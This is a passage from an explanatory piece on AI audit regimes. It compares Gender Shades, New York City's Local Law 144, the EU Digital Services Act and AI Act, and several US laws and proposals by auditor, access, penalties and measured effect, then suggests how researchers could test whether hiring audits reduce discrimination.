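| *Gender Shades* | Academics, uninvited | Black-box, as customers | Bad publicity | Named companies cut their error rates within months |
| Local Law 144 | An auditor the employer hires | Mostly hiring records; the law doesn't specify | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | One employer reported dropping its tools in the city; effect on discrimination unknown |
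| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | A firm the platform hires | The platform's data and premises | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Hard to separate from the Commission's own cases |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the developer; outside bodies for some systems | Authorities can demand documents, data and sometimes code | Up to 3% or €15 million | Too early to measure |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission or experts it appoints | API or source code | Up to 3% or €15 million, and limits on sale | Too early; powers began in August 2026 |
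| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No compulsory outside audit | None guaranteed to auditors | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations of RAISE | No measured effect on safety |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Licensed verification organisations | The models themselves | Civil penalties and court orders | Proposal only |
| Amodei's proposal | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | Inside the company | The government could block training | Proposal only |

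The clearest improvement came from *Gender Shades*, the audit with the least access and no legal force. Access and penalties can still matter elsewhere, because *Gender Shades* examined a fault that anyone could measure from outside and that the companies could fix cheaply. A developer that found a dangerous flaw in its most profitable model would have much more to lose by acting on it.

*Gender Shades* named companies, gave figures that readers could compare, and was followed by a second test by people who hadn't worked on the fixes. Local Law 144 could provide all three, but the city would have to list the employers that use covered tools, publish every audit in one format, and check a sample itself each year. The audits would also have to measure employers' actual decisions.

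Nobody yet knows whether any of these audit laws has reduced discrimination or made a model safer. Researchers could test this in hiring by comparing employers that use the same software in New York City and in places without an audit law. They would need selection rates from before and after July 2023, along with the rates for employers that stopped using their tools. Employers and vendors have those records, but Local Law 144 requires them to share only a yearly summary.
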